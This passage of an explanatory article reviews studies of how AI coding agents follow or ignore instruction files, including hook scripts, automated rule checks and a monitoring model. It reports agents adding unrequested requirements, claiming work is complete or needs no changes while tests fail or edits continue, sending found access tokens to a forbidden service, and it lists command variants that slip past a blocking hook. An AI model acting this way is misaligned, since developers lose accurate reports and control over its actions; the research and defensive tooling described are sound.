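| A written rule that takes precedence over existing code | 59 of 60 |

In a separate test, the written rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md worked in all 60 runs. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. Here the agent was right to follow the file rather than the code.

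A developer who had installed the sentence that puts code first would have given the agent two contradictory instructions about precedence, a combination neither team tested. With that sentence installed, the agent would presumably follow the code over an ordinary rule that doesn't mention precedence. If a team had just decided to move from npm to pnpm and had updated CLAUDE.md but not the scripts or the lockfile, the sentence would give the agent a good reason to keep using npm. Because the sentence is in one developer's personal file, the agent would still use pnpm for colleagues working on the same project without it.

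An instruction to follow the existing code is also ambiguous when that code is inconsistent. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents were asked to add a handler for tasks and follow the existing conventions. They adopted the less usual of two forms in 96% of runs when only the three existing task handlers used it, and in 4% when only the three project handlers did. When one of the three task handlers used a different style for field names, Sonnet 4.6 copied that style in 11 of 15 runs if the handler was the one that lists tasks, and never if it was either of the others. In a half-converted project, the result may therefore depend on which file the agent uses as its example. This problem didn't arise in the projects that Xu and Wu built, where the existing code was always consistent.

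### Two rules that one agent read differently

Rules can also conflict within a single instruction file. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Sandeep Dhuri tested a 278-word rules file that accidentally contained such a conflict. One line required any handler that can be retried, such as a payment call, to be idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. The handler had to demand a key from the caller so that it could recognise a repeated request and avoid charging a customer twice. Another line required the agent to implement exactly what each task asked and, if a requirement was ambiguous, to choose the strictest reading consistent with the task without inventing scope.

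One task asked for a way to issue API keys and didn't mention idempotency. Codex CLI wrote a handler that rejects every request without an idempotency key. The line about retries arguably applies, since a caller who repeated the request might end up with two API keys, but rejecting all such requests isn't quite what the task described. Dhuri's tests, which were hidden from the agent, never sent an idempotency key, so most of them failed.

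Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it. It passed 100% with a neutral file of about the same length, so the content of the rules caused the drop. The pass rates of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) each changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the task complete although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it wrote all passed because they checked its own version of the requirement.

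The 11 steps come from only four repositories, because each task had three steps and later steps inherited the faulty handler from the first. Codex CLI's score fell in six of the 12 repositories it attempted, and it ran each one once per version of the file. The repositories were tiny, with five to 12 hidden tests by the last step, and one added requirement could fail most of a suite. The results therefore don't show how often Codex CLI would read the line this way again. The cause of the drop is much clearer, because the agent mentioned the added requirement in its messages in all six repositories.

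The hidden tests also reflect one reading of the task. Dhuri wrote both the rules and the tests and took the looser view of the idempotency line, but accepts that the stricter one is defensible. Tests based on the stricter view would send a key and expect an error when it was missing. Codex CLI might then have scored well and the other three badly. The 31-point drop therefore shows that four agents can build different things from the same file, rather than measuring disobedience. It also shows that an agent that goes beyond the request may call the work complete without mentioning what it added.

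### Requests to keep refactoring

Agents can also follow a request for too long. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They used 60 Java codebases that needed little or no work: 50 short solutions to standard algorithm problems and ten highly graded pieces of student coursework. A second model played a developer who asked the agent to refactor on each of ten turns in the same session, but was not allowed to say what to change or why. Five models each did one run per codebase, for 3,000 turns in total.

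Only 454 of those turns left the code unchanged. Standard measures of code quality improved sharply on the first turn and hardly at all afterwards, while the code kept getting longer and the connections between its parts kept increasing. The table covers the algorithm problems and gives changed lines as multiples of the original program's length, so 8 means 800 lines added, deleted or edited in a 100-line program.

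| Model | First turn without an edit, on average | Lines changed up to then | Lines changed afterwards | Turns with an edit, among those where the reply claimed to be finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4× | 6.7× | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 5 | 8.2× | 1.4× | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Near 10 | 9.5× | 0.4× | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Near 10 | 20.5× | – | 4.0% |
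| GPT-5.4 | Near 10 | 31.0× | None | 16.0% |

On the coursework, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it claimed to be finished, more than twice the rate of any other model.

The last column is the most striking and the least reliable. To find claims of being finished, Jiang and colleagues searched each turn's reply and reasoning for phrases like "already well-refactored". When they checked this search against the 454 turns without edits, it found 430 of them, with a precision of 0.72. That implies about 597 flagged turns, of which about 167 contained edits. Those 167 turns count as false alarms in the check and as contradictions in the column. The paper doesn't report how many of them declared the work finished. A reply such as "the parser needs no further changes, so I only tidied the error messages" could count as a contradiction even though it is accurate.

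The low figures for the GPT models should be read with care for another reason. GPT-5.4 edited every algorithm program on every turn before the tenth, so any claim to be finished before then must have come with an edit, and its 16.0% is not evidence of restraint.

The number of lines changed after the first stop is better evidence, because counting lines doesn't require interpreting a reply. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, then changed more code than any other model when the requests continued. In one sense it was following instructions, since the simulated developer had asked again and no rule told it to stick to its earlier answer. But a developer can't rely on "this is already clean" as a settled judgement, because the model will change the code if asked again.

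Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated developer as a worst case, and they didn't check that the programs still worked afterwards. They also varied the reasoning effort for GPT-5.5 on one small program, with ten runs at each level. At higher effort, the model undid and redid earlier changes more often, so raising the setting doesn't seem to solve the problem.

### Comparing the rule, the reply and the diff

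When an agent seems to have disobeyed, a developer should compare the rule as the agent received it, the agent's final reply, and the diff (the lines added and removed). Any two of these can disagree, and the pattern of disagreement suggests where to look next.

| The diff | The reply | Likely situation | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the rule | Reports that the existing code does something else | The rule is out of date, or the team hasn't finished converting the code | Which convention the team wants now |
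| Breaks the rule | Doesn't mention it | A plain omission, or a competing instruction | The request, the other instruction files and the code nearest the edit |
| Adds something nobody asked for | Reports that the work is complete and the tests pass | The agent applied a rule more widely than its author meant | Tests that the agent didn't write |
| Contains edits | Reports that nothing needs changing | The agent complied with the latest request anyway, or the remark concerned only part of the code | Whether the edits improve anything |

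The diff has to cover the whole project. In the runs where Codex CLI rewrote old modules, a developer who looked only at the new feature would have seen code that matched AGENTS.md and might have missed the rewrites. It is also safer to run the tests as they stood before the session, because an agent that changes a convention may update the tests to match. After every run, Xu and Wu restored the original test files before counting a pass.

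The reply is a poor guide to what the agent did, but it is still worth reading. Because the developer can check it against the files, it is better evidence of what the agent noticed than an agent's explanation of a past error is of the error's cause. Claude Code's replies identified the stale rule in nearly every run, and Codex CLI's first message in each of the four worst repositories named the key it had started to require. In both cases, the developer could have found the conflict by reading the reply and checking whether the rule still matched what the team wanted.

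## What agents' commits and recorded sessions show

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the rules, the tasks and usually the codebase. Public repositories offer evidence from real projects, because they contain the instruction files and the commits agents made while those files were in effect. Some developers also publish their agent sessions.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of instruction files from 268 repositories, along with 6,541 commits by the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot. For each rule in a file, they checked whether the commits made under that version of the file complied.

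### From a sentence in a file to a compliance rate

Suppose a file requires method names in camelCase, such as `getUserName`. The study handled a rule like this in five steps:

1. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, extracted the rule and judged whether it was explicit, actionable (a concrete thing an agent can do) and observable (something a script could check in the changed files). "Run the linter" is explicit and actionable, but running a linter leaves nothing in the files.
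2. The same model described what compliance would look like. Here, every method name that the commit adds or changes must fit the camelCase pattern.
3. A second small model wrote ten scripts to check for this, and ten tests for the scripts. Each test was a pair of invented commits, one that followed the rule and one that broke it.
4. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two tests and at least one other script largely agreed with it.
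5. They ran the accepted script on every real commit that touched a relevant type of file. The rule's compliance rate is the share of those commits that passed.

Most of the rules dropped out along the way.

| Stage | Rules left |
| --- | --- |
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Explicit | 10,324 |
| Also actionable | 8,726 |
| Also observable | 6,552 |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 |
| With at least one commit to check | 2,053 |

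The 2,053 rules that reached the last stage are 31.3% of the observable rules, and they aren't a random selection. Rules about building and running the project made up 8.8% of the actionable rules but only 2.9% of the observable ones. Only 18 of 99 observable security rules reached the last stage, because the scripts worked less often for security rules and few commits touched the relevant files.

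The figure of 6,552 is probably too high. One researcher checked 84 of the files by hand and found that the model's observability labels were correct for 85.0% of the rules. Nearly all the errors were rules the model should have left out.

### Always followed or never followed

The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but few rules had a rate close to that. Agents followed 1,116 rules (54.4%) in every commit checked, 766 (37.3%) in none, and 171 (8.3%) in some.

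The small number of commits per rule explains only part of this pattern. Half of the rules had three commits or fewer, and the 540 rules with just one could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. But of the 819 rules with at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. If agents followed every rule in a random 60% of commits, a rule with five commits would be at an extreme only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵).

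Faulty scripts could explain part of it, because they tend to give the same wrong answer for every commit. In a hand check of 94 accepted scripts, 27 didn't implement their rule correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a file says to name tests after the module, "for example `parser_test.py`", such a script might look for `parser_test.py` in every commit and record a violation each time, even if the agent always follows the rule.

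Scripts could also be too lenient. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% reported compliance for a commit that contained nothing relevant. The researchers tried to exclude such commits by file type, but a Python file with no methods would still pass the camelCase rule. They call their non-compliance figure a floor because lenient scripts can only make agents look more compliant. But they acknowledge elsewhere that overly strict scripts have the opposite effect, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

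### Differences between kinds of rule and between agents

The table shows seven of the 18 categories with results.

| Category | Rules checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building and running | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
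| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

Implementation details include naming conventions such as camelCase. Development process includes commit message format and branch naming. Claude Code's built-in guidance on commits may partly explain the low figure for development process. But only 14 of those 50 rules had three or more commits, and with so few the gap is no longer statistically significant. Agents followed implementation rules more often than testing rules, and this was the only difference between categories that remained however many commits the researchers required.

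Mean compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held up, although the effect is small. It doesn't show that Copilot is better at following instructions, because the researchers didn't adjust for differences in projects, programming languages or the kinds of rules in each agent's files.

### Two repositories with the same average

Two repositories with the same 60% average can have quite different problems. In this invented example, each repository has five rules, and a script checks each rule against ten commits.

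| Rule | Repository A | Repository B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method names in camelCase | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| New packages in pnpm's lockfile | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tests in the `tests` folder | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| A changelog entry for each change | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| A ticket number in the commit message | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

In repository A, the developer has two rules to investigate. They may be in a file that the harness doesn't load, conflict with another instruction, or be out of date. Rewriting the whole file would needlessly risk breaking the three rules that work. In repository B, the agent evidently receives every rule but applies each one unreliably, so the problem isn't in any single line. A check that runs on every commit would help more there than editing the file again.

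Case A also takes less checking than case B. In A, one commit is enough to find both broken rules if the developer checks all five. A developer who checks only two rules, chosen at random, has a 30% chance of picking two that work and concluding that they all do. In B, a developer who looks at only one commit might see four rules followed and blame the fifth, even though a different rule would be broken next time.

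Repositories like B seem to be uncommon, since so few of the rules that Voria and colleagues checked had intermediate rates.

### What the commits leave out

A commit contains the end product, and several different histories can lead to the same one.

The harness may never have loaded the file. Voria and colleagues matched files with commits by repository and date, which shows that a file existed but not that it was in the context window. They also don't mention checking whether the file was meant for the agent that made the commit. If Codex made a commit in a project whose only instruction file was CLAUDE.md, Codex probably never received the file's rules.

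Some of an agent's steps leave no trace in its commits. An agent that ran every test can produce the same commit as one that ran none, so a developer needs the session log to check whether the agent followed a rule about verifying its work.

A commit may follow the instructions only because a developer intervened. Voria and colleagues used only commits with strong signs of an agent's involvement, such as a bot account or a line naming the agent as co-author. But a co-author line doesn't show how much the developer changed before committing. An agent might also run `npm install`, then delete `package-lock.json` and start again with pnpm after the developer corrects it. The commit would count as compliance, although the developer had to enforce the rule.

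A counted violation may have been in the file before the agent's commit. The scripts received each changed file in full, before and after the commit, but not a list of the changed lines. If a rule bans TypeScript's `any` and the file already had one, a script that searches the whole file will count a violation even if the agent only fixed a typo.

Finally, the agent might have done the same thing without the rule. Any agent would probably use camelCase in a JavaScript project that already uses it throughout. The study didn't compare the work with the same work done without the instruction, so 59.8% measures agreement between files and commits, not the effect of the files. Even a rule with 100% compliance may have no effect, which a developer could test by deleting it and seeing whether the rate changes.

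### Why 59.8% and the experimental rates don't compare

Voria and colleagues' 59.8% is close to the 60–68% that McMillan measured for files of different lengths only by coincidence, so the two results don't together show that agents follow instructions about 60% of the time. McMillan counted functions, while Voria and colleagues counted commits and then averaged over rules, so a rule with one commit had as much weight as a rule with a hundred.

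Measured compliance can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted per function or per commit. On McMillan's three longer tasks, Claude added the required comment to most functions but left it out at least once in nearly every session. If each session had ended in one commit, and a commit counted as compliant only when every new function had the comment, compliance would have been at most 2.3%.

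The rules also differ. Claude never added McMillan's comment without the instruction, whereas many rules in real files match what agents do anyway. The agents come from different periods too. Voria and colleagues combined two datasets first published in 2025, so many of the commits probably come from models that developers have since replaced.

### How often developers push back

Unlike commits, recorded sessions include the developer reading the agent's work and objecting to it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that saves agent sessions alongside the commits they lead to. The April version has nearly 6,000 sessions from more than 200 public repositories, with over 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls. About 85% of the data comes from Claude Code.

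Developers pushed back after 39% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 5%. (A turn is one prompt and everything the agent does in response.) Pushback comes in three forms:

- A correction redirects the agent, as in "you changed the wrong file".
- A rejection refuses or reverses the work, as in "undo that".
- A failure report tells the agent that something doesn't work, as in "same error, try again".

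These rates stayed fairly stable as the dataset grew to cover January to September 2026. They are approximate because a small model labelled the messages. Its labels matched human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, and on the exact type in 67. Two people labelling independently agreed on whether a message was pushback 94% of the time.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only 1.4% of turns. Developers objected or interrupted about 30 times as often as it asked. In one session, the user asked for a README update, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections.

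In these sessions, only 44.3% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. A study of commits therefore examines only the code that developers kept, and it may miss code that broke a rule because the developer deleted it.

### Broken instructions, faulty work and changed wishes

The 39% includes both ignored instructions and changes of mind, which Baumann and colleagues' categories don't separate. They count as corrections both "I said X not Y", where the agent ignored an instruction, and "actually, let's do X instead", where the developer had a new idea.

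Tang and colleagues come closer to an answer. Their dataset includes 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, and they sorted each episode of pushback by what had gone wrong. The results differ between agents built into a code editor and agents run from the command line.

| What went wrong | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
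| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| It ran malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label. For example, an agent that reports finishing a required file that doesn't exist has both broken a constraint and misreported its work.

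Tang and colleagues found only about 0.05 episodes per turn in command-line sessions, a much lower rate than 39% of turns. Roughly half of those episodes involve a broken instruction, so by their count a developer visibly objects to a broken constraint two or three times in 100 turns. They treated a run of complaints about one problem as a single episode, required quotations as evidence, and discarded almost half of what their first pass had flagged. Many of the broken constraints were typed into the chat, and the study doesn't separate them from rules in an instruction file.

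Neither study reports how much of the pushback came from developers changing what they wanted. Tang and colleagues compared the agent's work with what the developer had asked for, so a new request shouldn't count as an episode. Baumann and colleagues classified whole sessions and found that the developer mainly kept changing the goal in 5% of sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and in 10% of the others. Frequent changes of goal are therefore unlikely to explain most of the pushback, although a developer with a stable goal can still change a detail.

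Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell while the share involving broken constraints rose. Agents did not necessarily get worse at following instructions, because the share would also rise if broken constraints became rarer but faulty code declined faster.

In the 1,504 episodes where the log shows a resolution, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.5% of cases and by itself in 3.0%, and the developer took over in the rest. The 3.0% is bound to be low, because the researchers only recorded an episode if the developer had objected, which leaves out most cases where an agent fixed its mistake before anyone commented. The log shows no outcome for 90.7% of episodes, since people report failures more readily than they confirm fixes.

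### What the transcripts leave out

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) note in *SWE-WhatIf* that recorded sessions leave out tests that developers run on their own, dissatisfaction they never express, and corrections they make directly in the editor, such as fixing a variable name. Small violations are probably the most likely to go unrecorded, because fixing them takes less effort than describing them. Tang and colleagues also had the reverse problem, because their first pass often counted a step as skipped when the agent might have carried it out outside the saved conversation.

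The sample is also unusual because these developers chose to publish their sessions, and in April just under a fifth of the SWE-chat sessions came from Entire's own repository. If a developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, there was often no commit to attach the session to, so the worst sessions are underrepresented.

Pushback rates are also an unsafe way to compare agents, because an agent that receives harder work or has a stricter user will get more complaints, whatever its quality. Replaying the recorded messages to a second agent doesn't solve this, because each message responds to what the first agent did. For example, a complaint about an early commit makes no sense if the second agent hasn't committed anything.

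Kim and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having a model play the developer. Their system extracts what the developer wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request, then replies to whatever the new agent does. They tested it on 89 recorded sessions with two versions of Claude Code, one told to repeat the actions the real developer had objected to and one told to avoid them. The version told to avoid them scored better in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The score combined the share of goals met with the number of messages the simulated developer sent.

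If the simulation captured the developers' objections perfectly, the figure would probably be well above 66.3%, although an agent can also fail for unrelated reasons. In about half of the replays, the simulated developer asked for work that the real one never requested. A developer with a saved session could replay it this way to compare two instruction files on realistic work, but would have to read the simulated replies before trusting the result.

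## Workarounds and the evidence that they help

A workaround helps only if it addresses the cause of the failure. Rewording the pnpm rule does nothing if the harness never loads the file, and starting a new session won't help if the rule is out of date.

| Workaround | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove or correct stale rules | The agent follows a rule that no longer fits the project | Tested, with a large effect |
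| State which source prevails | The file and the code disagree | Tested, with a large effect, but could backfire if the code is the outdated source |
| Give a reason | The agent has the rule and doesn't apply it | Tested; helped one model and hurt another |
| Offer an alternative to a ban | The agent has no acceptable route to its goal | Recommended, with a few individual reports |
| Start a fresh session | Compaction dropped a rule, or failed attempts fill the context window | Recommended, with indirect evidence |
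| Set smaller tasks | Compliance falls late in a session | Recommended, with indirect evidence |
| Restate the rule | The agent has the rule and doesn't apply it | Tested after a violation; otherwise mostly recommended |
| Load rules only when relevant | A long file gives each rule less attention | Recommended |
| Add a hook or an automated check | Any failure that a script can recognise | Tested |
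| Have a second model watch or review | Failures that no script can recognise | Tested, with small gains and some losses |

### Changing the text

Developers have strong reason to remove stale rules, because agents followed them even when all the existing code did something else. Knowing which rules to remove is harder. Anthropic suggests asking of each line whether Claude would make mistakes without it. A developer can test this, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) did in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* with a personal repository that three agents edited daily for six weeks.

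Hassanzadeh Aliabadi picked five past failures and restored the repository to its state just before each fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted each original task three times without the fix and three times with it. It completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the old failure never appeared, with or without the fix. The 30 sessions took ten minutes in total and cost about $3.55.

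Only one of those three cases tested a written rule, which told agents to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. Sonnet 5.5 did this in all six runs, with or without the rule. But with no failures in three runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 71%, and the original mistakes came from other models or another harness. A developer should do more runs before deleting a rule that matters. Deleting a redundant rule saves tokens, but McMillan's null result on file length gives little reason to expect agents to follow the remaining rules better.

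A sentence telling agents to prioritize existing code over documentation is the best-supported addition to an instruction file that has fallen behind the code. Adding reasons to instructions is less likely to help a team that uses several models, because the effect depends on the model.

The evidence for replacing a ban with an alternative is mostly anecdotal, such as Vincent's added line about test coverage and Arseni's failed `pnpm add` ban. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites contrary evidence from a study in which explicit prohibitions were the only standalone rules that improved performance. Settling the question for the package manager would require comparing "never run `npm install`" with "add packages using `pnpm add`" on the same tasks. Until then, a developer can include both, because the ban alone doesn't specify what to run instead.

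### Changing the session

Anthropic advises clearing the conversation after two failed corrections of the same problem. It claims that a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections, but gives no figures. Woolford and Suzuki found that compaction can lose a decision, but starting afresh can too, so the developer should first write down anything that exists only in the conversation. The evidence for using smaller tasks is similarly limited. Compliance fell as sessions went on in some of McMillan's tasks, but nobody split those tasks to see whether it helped.

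There is better evidence for restating a rule, at least after the agent has broken it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, one message naming the broken clause was nearly always enough to make agents run the required checks. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a harness that inserts a short reminder just before the agent tends to go wrong, such as when it is about to declare a job complete with items left on its to-do list. The theory is that the original instruction loses influence as the conversation grows, even though it is still in the context window. Frequent reminders may lose their effect, though. With the hook that kept ordering it to reread a file of coding rules, Claude was eventually rereading only ten lines.

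If a developer keeps typing the same rule into the chat, it probably belongs in the instruction file. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn coding sessions, compliance declined much less over successive turns for rules in a repository's policy files than for rules in the user's messages. For text that has to stay outside that file, Anthropic documents a `SessionStart` hook that puts it back into the context window after every compaction.

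Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends loading specialised rules only when the agent reads a matching file. This suits a rule about how to write API handlers better than the pnpm rule, because an agent can run `npm install` without opening `package.json` or any other file that would trigger loading. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that selects rules by task instead. Its developers derived 15 guardrails from 461 records of failed runs, and the system loads only those in the category that fits the current instruction, before the agent uses any tools. A package rule would then load in time, provided the system identifies that the task needs a new package.

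### One ban in three forms

The package-manager ban can be written as a sentence, a hook or a lockfile check. As a sentence, it might read: "Add packages with `pnpm add`. Never run `npm install`, which creates a second lockfile." A model that applies this will probably also avoid `yarn add` and keep npm commands out of new scripts, even though the instruction doesn't mention them. When the model doesn't apply it, nothing stops the command or alerts the developer.

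For the hook, the developer registers a script to run before each shell command. Claude Code sends the script the proposed command as structured data, and the script could be as short as this:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
if echo "$command" | grep -qE '(^|[;&|[:space:]])npm[[:space:]]+(install|i|add|ci)([[:space:]]|$)'
then
  echo "This project uses pnpm. Run pnpm add <package> instead." >&2
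  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

A hook that exits with code 2 cancels the command and sends Claude a message giving the reason. According to Anthropic, the hook blocks the command even when the developer has turned off permission prompts.

The script blocks `npm install` and `cd web && npm i axios`. It misses `npm --prefix web install`, because an option comes between the two words it looks for. It also misses `make setup` if the npm command is inside the makefile. It wrongly blocks `git commit -m "Replace npm install with pnpm"`, which only mentions the command.

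Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a hook to block destructive commands. It missed `git reset --hard` when an option came between `git` and `reset`, and it blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted a forbidden command. The hook was still useful. Across 74 sessions, it blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to force changes onto the shared repository, though these counts don't show how many of the blocked commands would have done damage.

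Hooks can also fail and let commands through. If a script crashes with exit code 1, Claude Code normally runs the command anyway. The script above depends on `jq`, and if that program is missing, it receives an empty command and approves everything. A new hook can't be trusted until it has blocked a deliberate violation in a disposable copy of the project. Anthropic also advises using permission rules for a hard ban, because a hook's optional command filter is only best-effort.

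The lockfile check runs on a server for every pull request. It fails if `package-lock.json` exists or if `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile` finds that pnpm's lockfile doesn't match `package.json`. It catches a mismatch whether an agent, a colleague or a script caused it.

| Form | Catches | Misses | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | Anything the model recognises as a violation | Every occasion when the model doesn't apply it | Before the agent chooses a command |
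| Hook | Commands that match its pattern | Unlisted variants, and npm run from inside another program | Before the command runs |
| Lockfile check | A wrong or inconsistent result from any source | npm commands whose traces the agent removed | After the work, before merging |

None of the three would have saved Arseni the lost hour. That agent used pnpm, and pnpm consistently recorded the wrong version of React Native. Catching the error would have required a check on the version number, which someone would have had to think of beforehand.

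### Rules that no script can check

Many rules are hard to turn into scripts. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* reports that only 62.9% could be converted, even after excluding rules whose effects wouldn't be visible in the changed files.

Some rules concern steps that leave no trace in the code, such as running the tests before declaring the work done. A hook can run the tests whenever Claude tries to end its turn and block it from stopping until they pass. (Claude Code lets the turn end after eight consecutive blocks with no tool call in between.) But the hook can only run existing tests, and an agent that has misread the task may write tests based on the same misreading, as Codex CLI did with the idempotency rule.

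Checking other rules requires judgement about the purpose of the code. The instruction file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids using another component's storage keys when the only purpose is to change that component. A script would have to work out which component owns a key and why the new code uses it. "Do only what the task asks" is harder still to check, because what it allows changes with every request.

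A check also covers only the limits that somebody listed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* included a filter that blocked requests to forbidden addresses. Agents tried to reach one in 5 of 90 runs, and the filter stopped all 11 requests. But it didn't stop one agent, OpenCode, from sending the service access tokens it had found. OpenCode did this in all five of its runs without the rules file, each on a different repository. With the rules file, it tried to use such a token in only one of five runs, and the filter blocked that attempt. Five runs are too few to be sure, but this suggests that written rules may discourage behaviour a filter's author didn't anticipate.

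The rules that are easiest to check with a script may be the ones models already follow most reliably. In *MTAC-IFBench*, models complied almost perfectly with isolated rules, such as those on file paths and text encoding. They did much worse on rules that required planning and coordination across the whole job, which scripts are least likely to capture.

### Turning a whole file into checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automated the conversion. ContextCov splits an instruction file into separate rules, keeping the headings above each one so that "use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project. A model rewrites each rule as a complete statement and sorts it by type. Claude Code then writes the check:

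- For a rule about commands, ContextCov places a small program named after the banned one, such as `npm`, where the system will find it first. This also catches npm commands inside a makefile.
- For a rule about code, it searches the structure of the source files for forbidden patterns.
- For a rule about architecture, it examines which modules import which others. If the rule depends on intent, a model judges the change and can issue only a warning.

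The checks go into a file that developers can read and edit. Whenever the agent fails a check, it gets a message naming the rule it broke, and there can be up to five rounds of correction.

Sharma tested this with GPT-5.2 in the OpenCode harness on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from 12 Python projects. The test compared three groups with the same instruction files: one with no further feedback, one with comments from Claude Opus 4.5 acting as a critic, and one with ContextCov.

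| | Rules in the prompt only | Critic model | ContextCov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final code with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Time spent on feedback per task | – | 134 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Total time per task, on average | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% is large, but the measure favours ContextCov because the same checks that sent corrections to its agent also decided whether the final code was clean. The result shows that agents usually fix a violation when a program points it out, but not that 88.3% of the code met the intent of the rules.

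Sharma ran the 788 checks over the projects' existing code, where they flagged 5,435 violations. People reviewed a sample of 384 and confirmed 82.8%, so about one in six was a false alarm. Some false alarms are deliberate, since ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm" blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere, even in a folder where npm is the right choice. Sharma regards such a block as a prompt to write the rule more precisely, but it is also a drawback, especially for an agent working unattended.

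The 50.3% figure for the critic is doubtful. The paper reports that 151 of the 300 patches were clean according to the executable checks, with an average of 1.01 violations, and it gives the same two numbers for the critic's own verdicts on those patches. Two different evaluation methods would be unlikely to match so closely, so the figure may not come from the checks. The finding that the critic had no effect on solved tasks doesn't depend on this figure.

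ContextCov's gain in solved tasks is less certain than its gain in compliance. It solved 13 more tasks than the prompt alone (p = 0.031), but this difference wouldn't be statistically significant after a standard correction for the three comparisons Sharma made. A model generated the instruction files from contribution guides, linter settings and automated test configurations, and rules from such sources are probably easier to check than the ones developers write by hand. The average run took 29% longer than with the prompt alone, not counting the time to generate the checks.

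### A second model that watches the session

Meta's *Wink*, published in February 2026, uses a second model to read the session at fixed intervals while the coding agent keeps working. If the second model detects a known kind of misbehaviour, the harness inserts a correction that the developer doesn't see. In one case, a developer had asked for a particular code-review tool, but the agent began reading the code itself. It ran the tool after a correction.

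Meta's engineers derived the categories from hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with a "Dislike". A model then searched about 42,800 ordinary sessions for them:

| Misbehaviour | Share of sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Not following instructions | 16.0% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.6% |
| Repeating the same actions without progress | 5.2% |
| Repeated failures in calling tools | 14.0% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

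Agents recovered in 90.9% of sessions with one correction and 79.1% of sessions with several. For ignored instructions and unrequested changes together, the rates were 87.8% and 78.5%. A judging model counted a session as recovered if the misbehaviour didn't return in the next 15 steps and the agent made progress.

Most of that recovery can't safely be credited to the corrections. Some agents would have recovered anyway, and some corrections described in the paper arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem itself. Sessions with only one correction are also more likely to be ones where the agent recovered, because a session where the problem kept returning would usually have received more.

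A separate comparison included a control group of sessions in which Wink checked for misbehaviour but sent no corrections. Its inspections found a problem 18.6% of the time in those sessions, and 15.1% of the time in sessions with corrections. This reduction of about a fifth is statistically significant, but far smaller than eliminating nine problems in ten.

The live trial split Meta's traffic in half for 15 days. With Wink on, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often. These gains are small, but at Meta's scale they may well cover the cost of the extra model. The results don't include a direct measure of compliance with instructions, so the drop in interventions is the nearest evidence.

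The engineers found that sessions most often failed to recover because the agent had ignored the correction (37%). Like CLAUDE.md, a correction from a second model is text that the coding model can fail to apply.

### Review by a second agent

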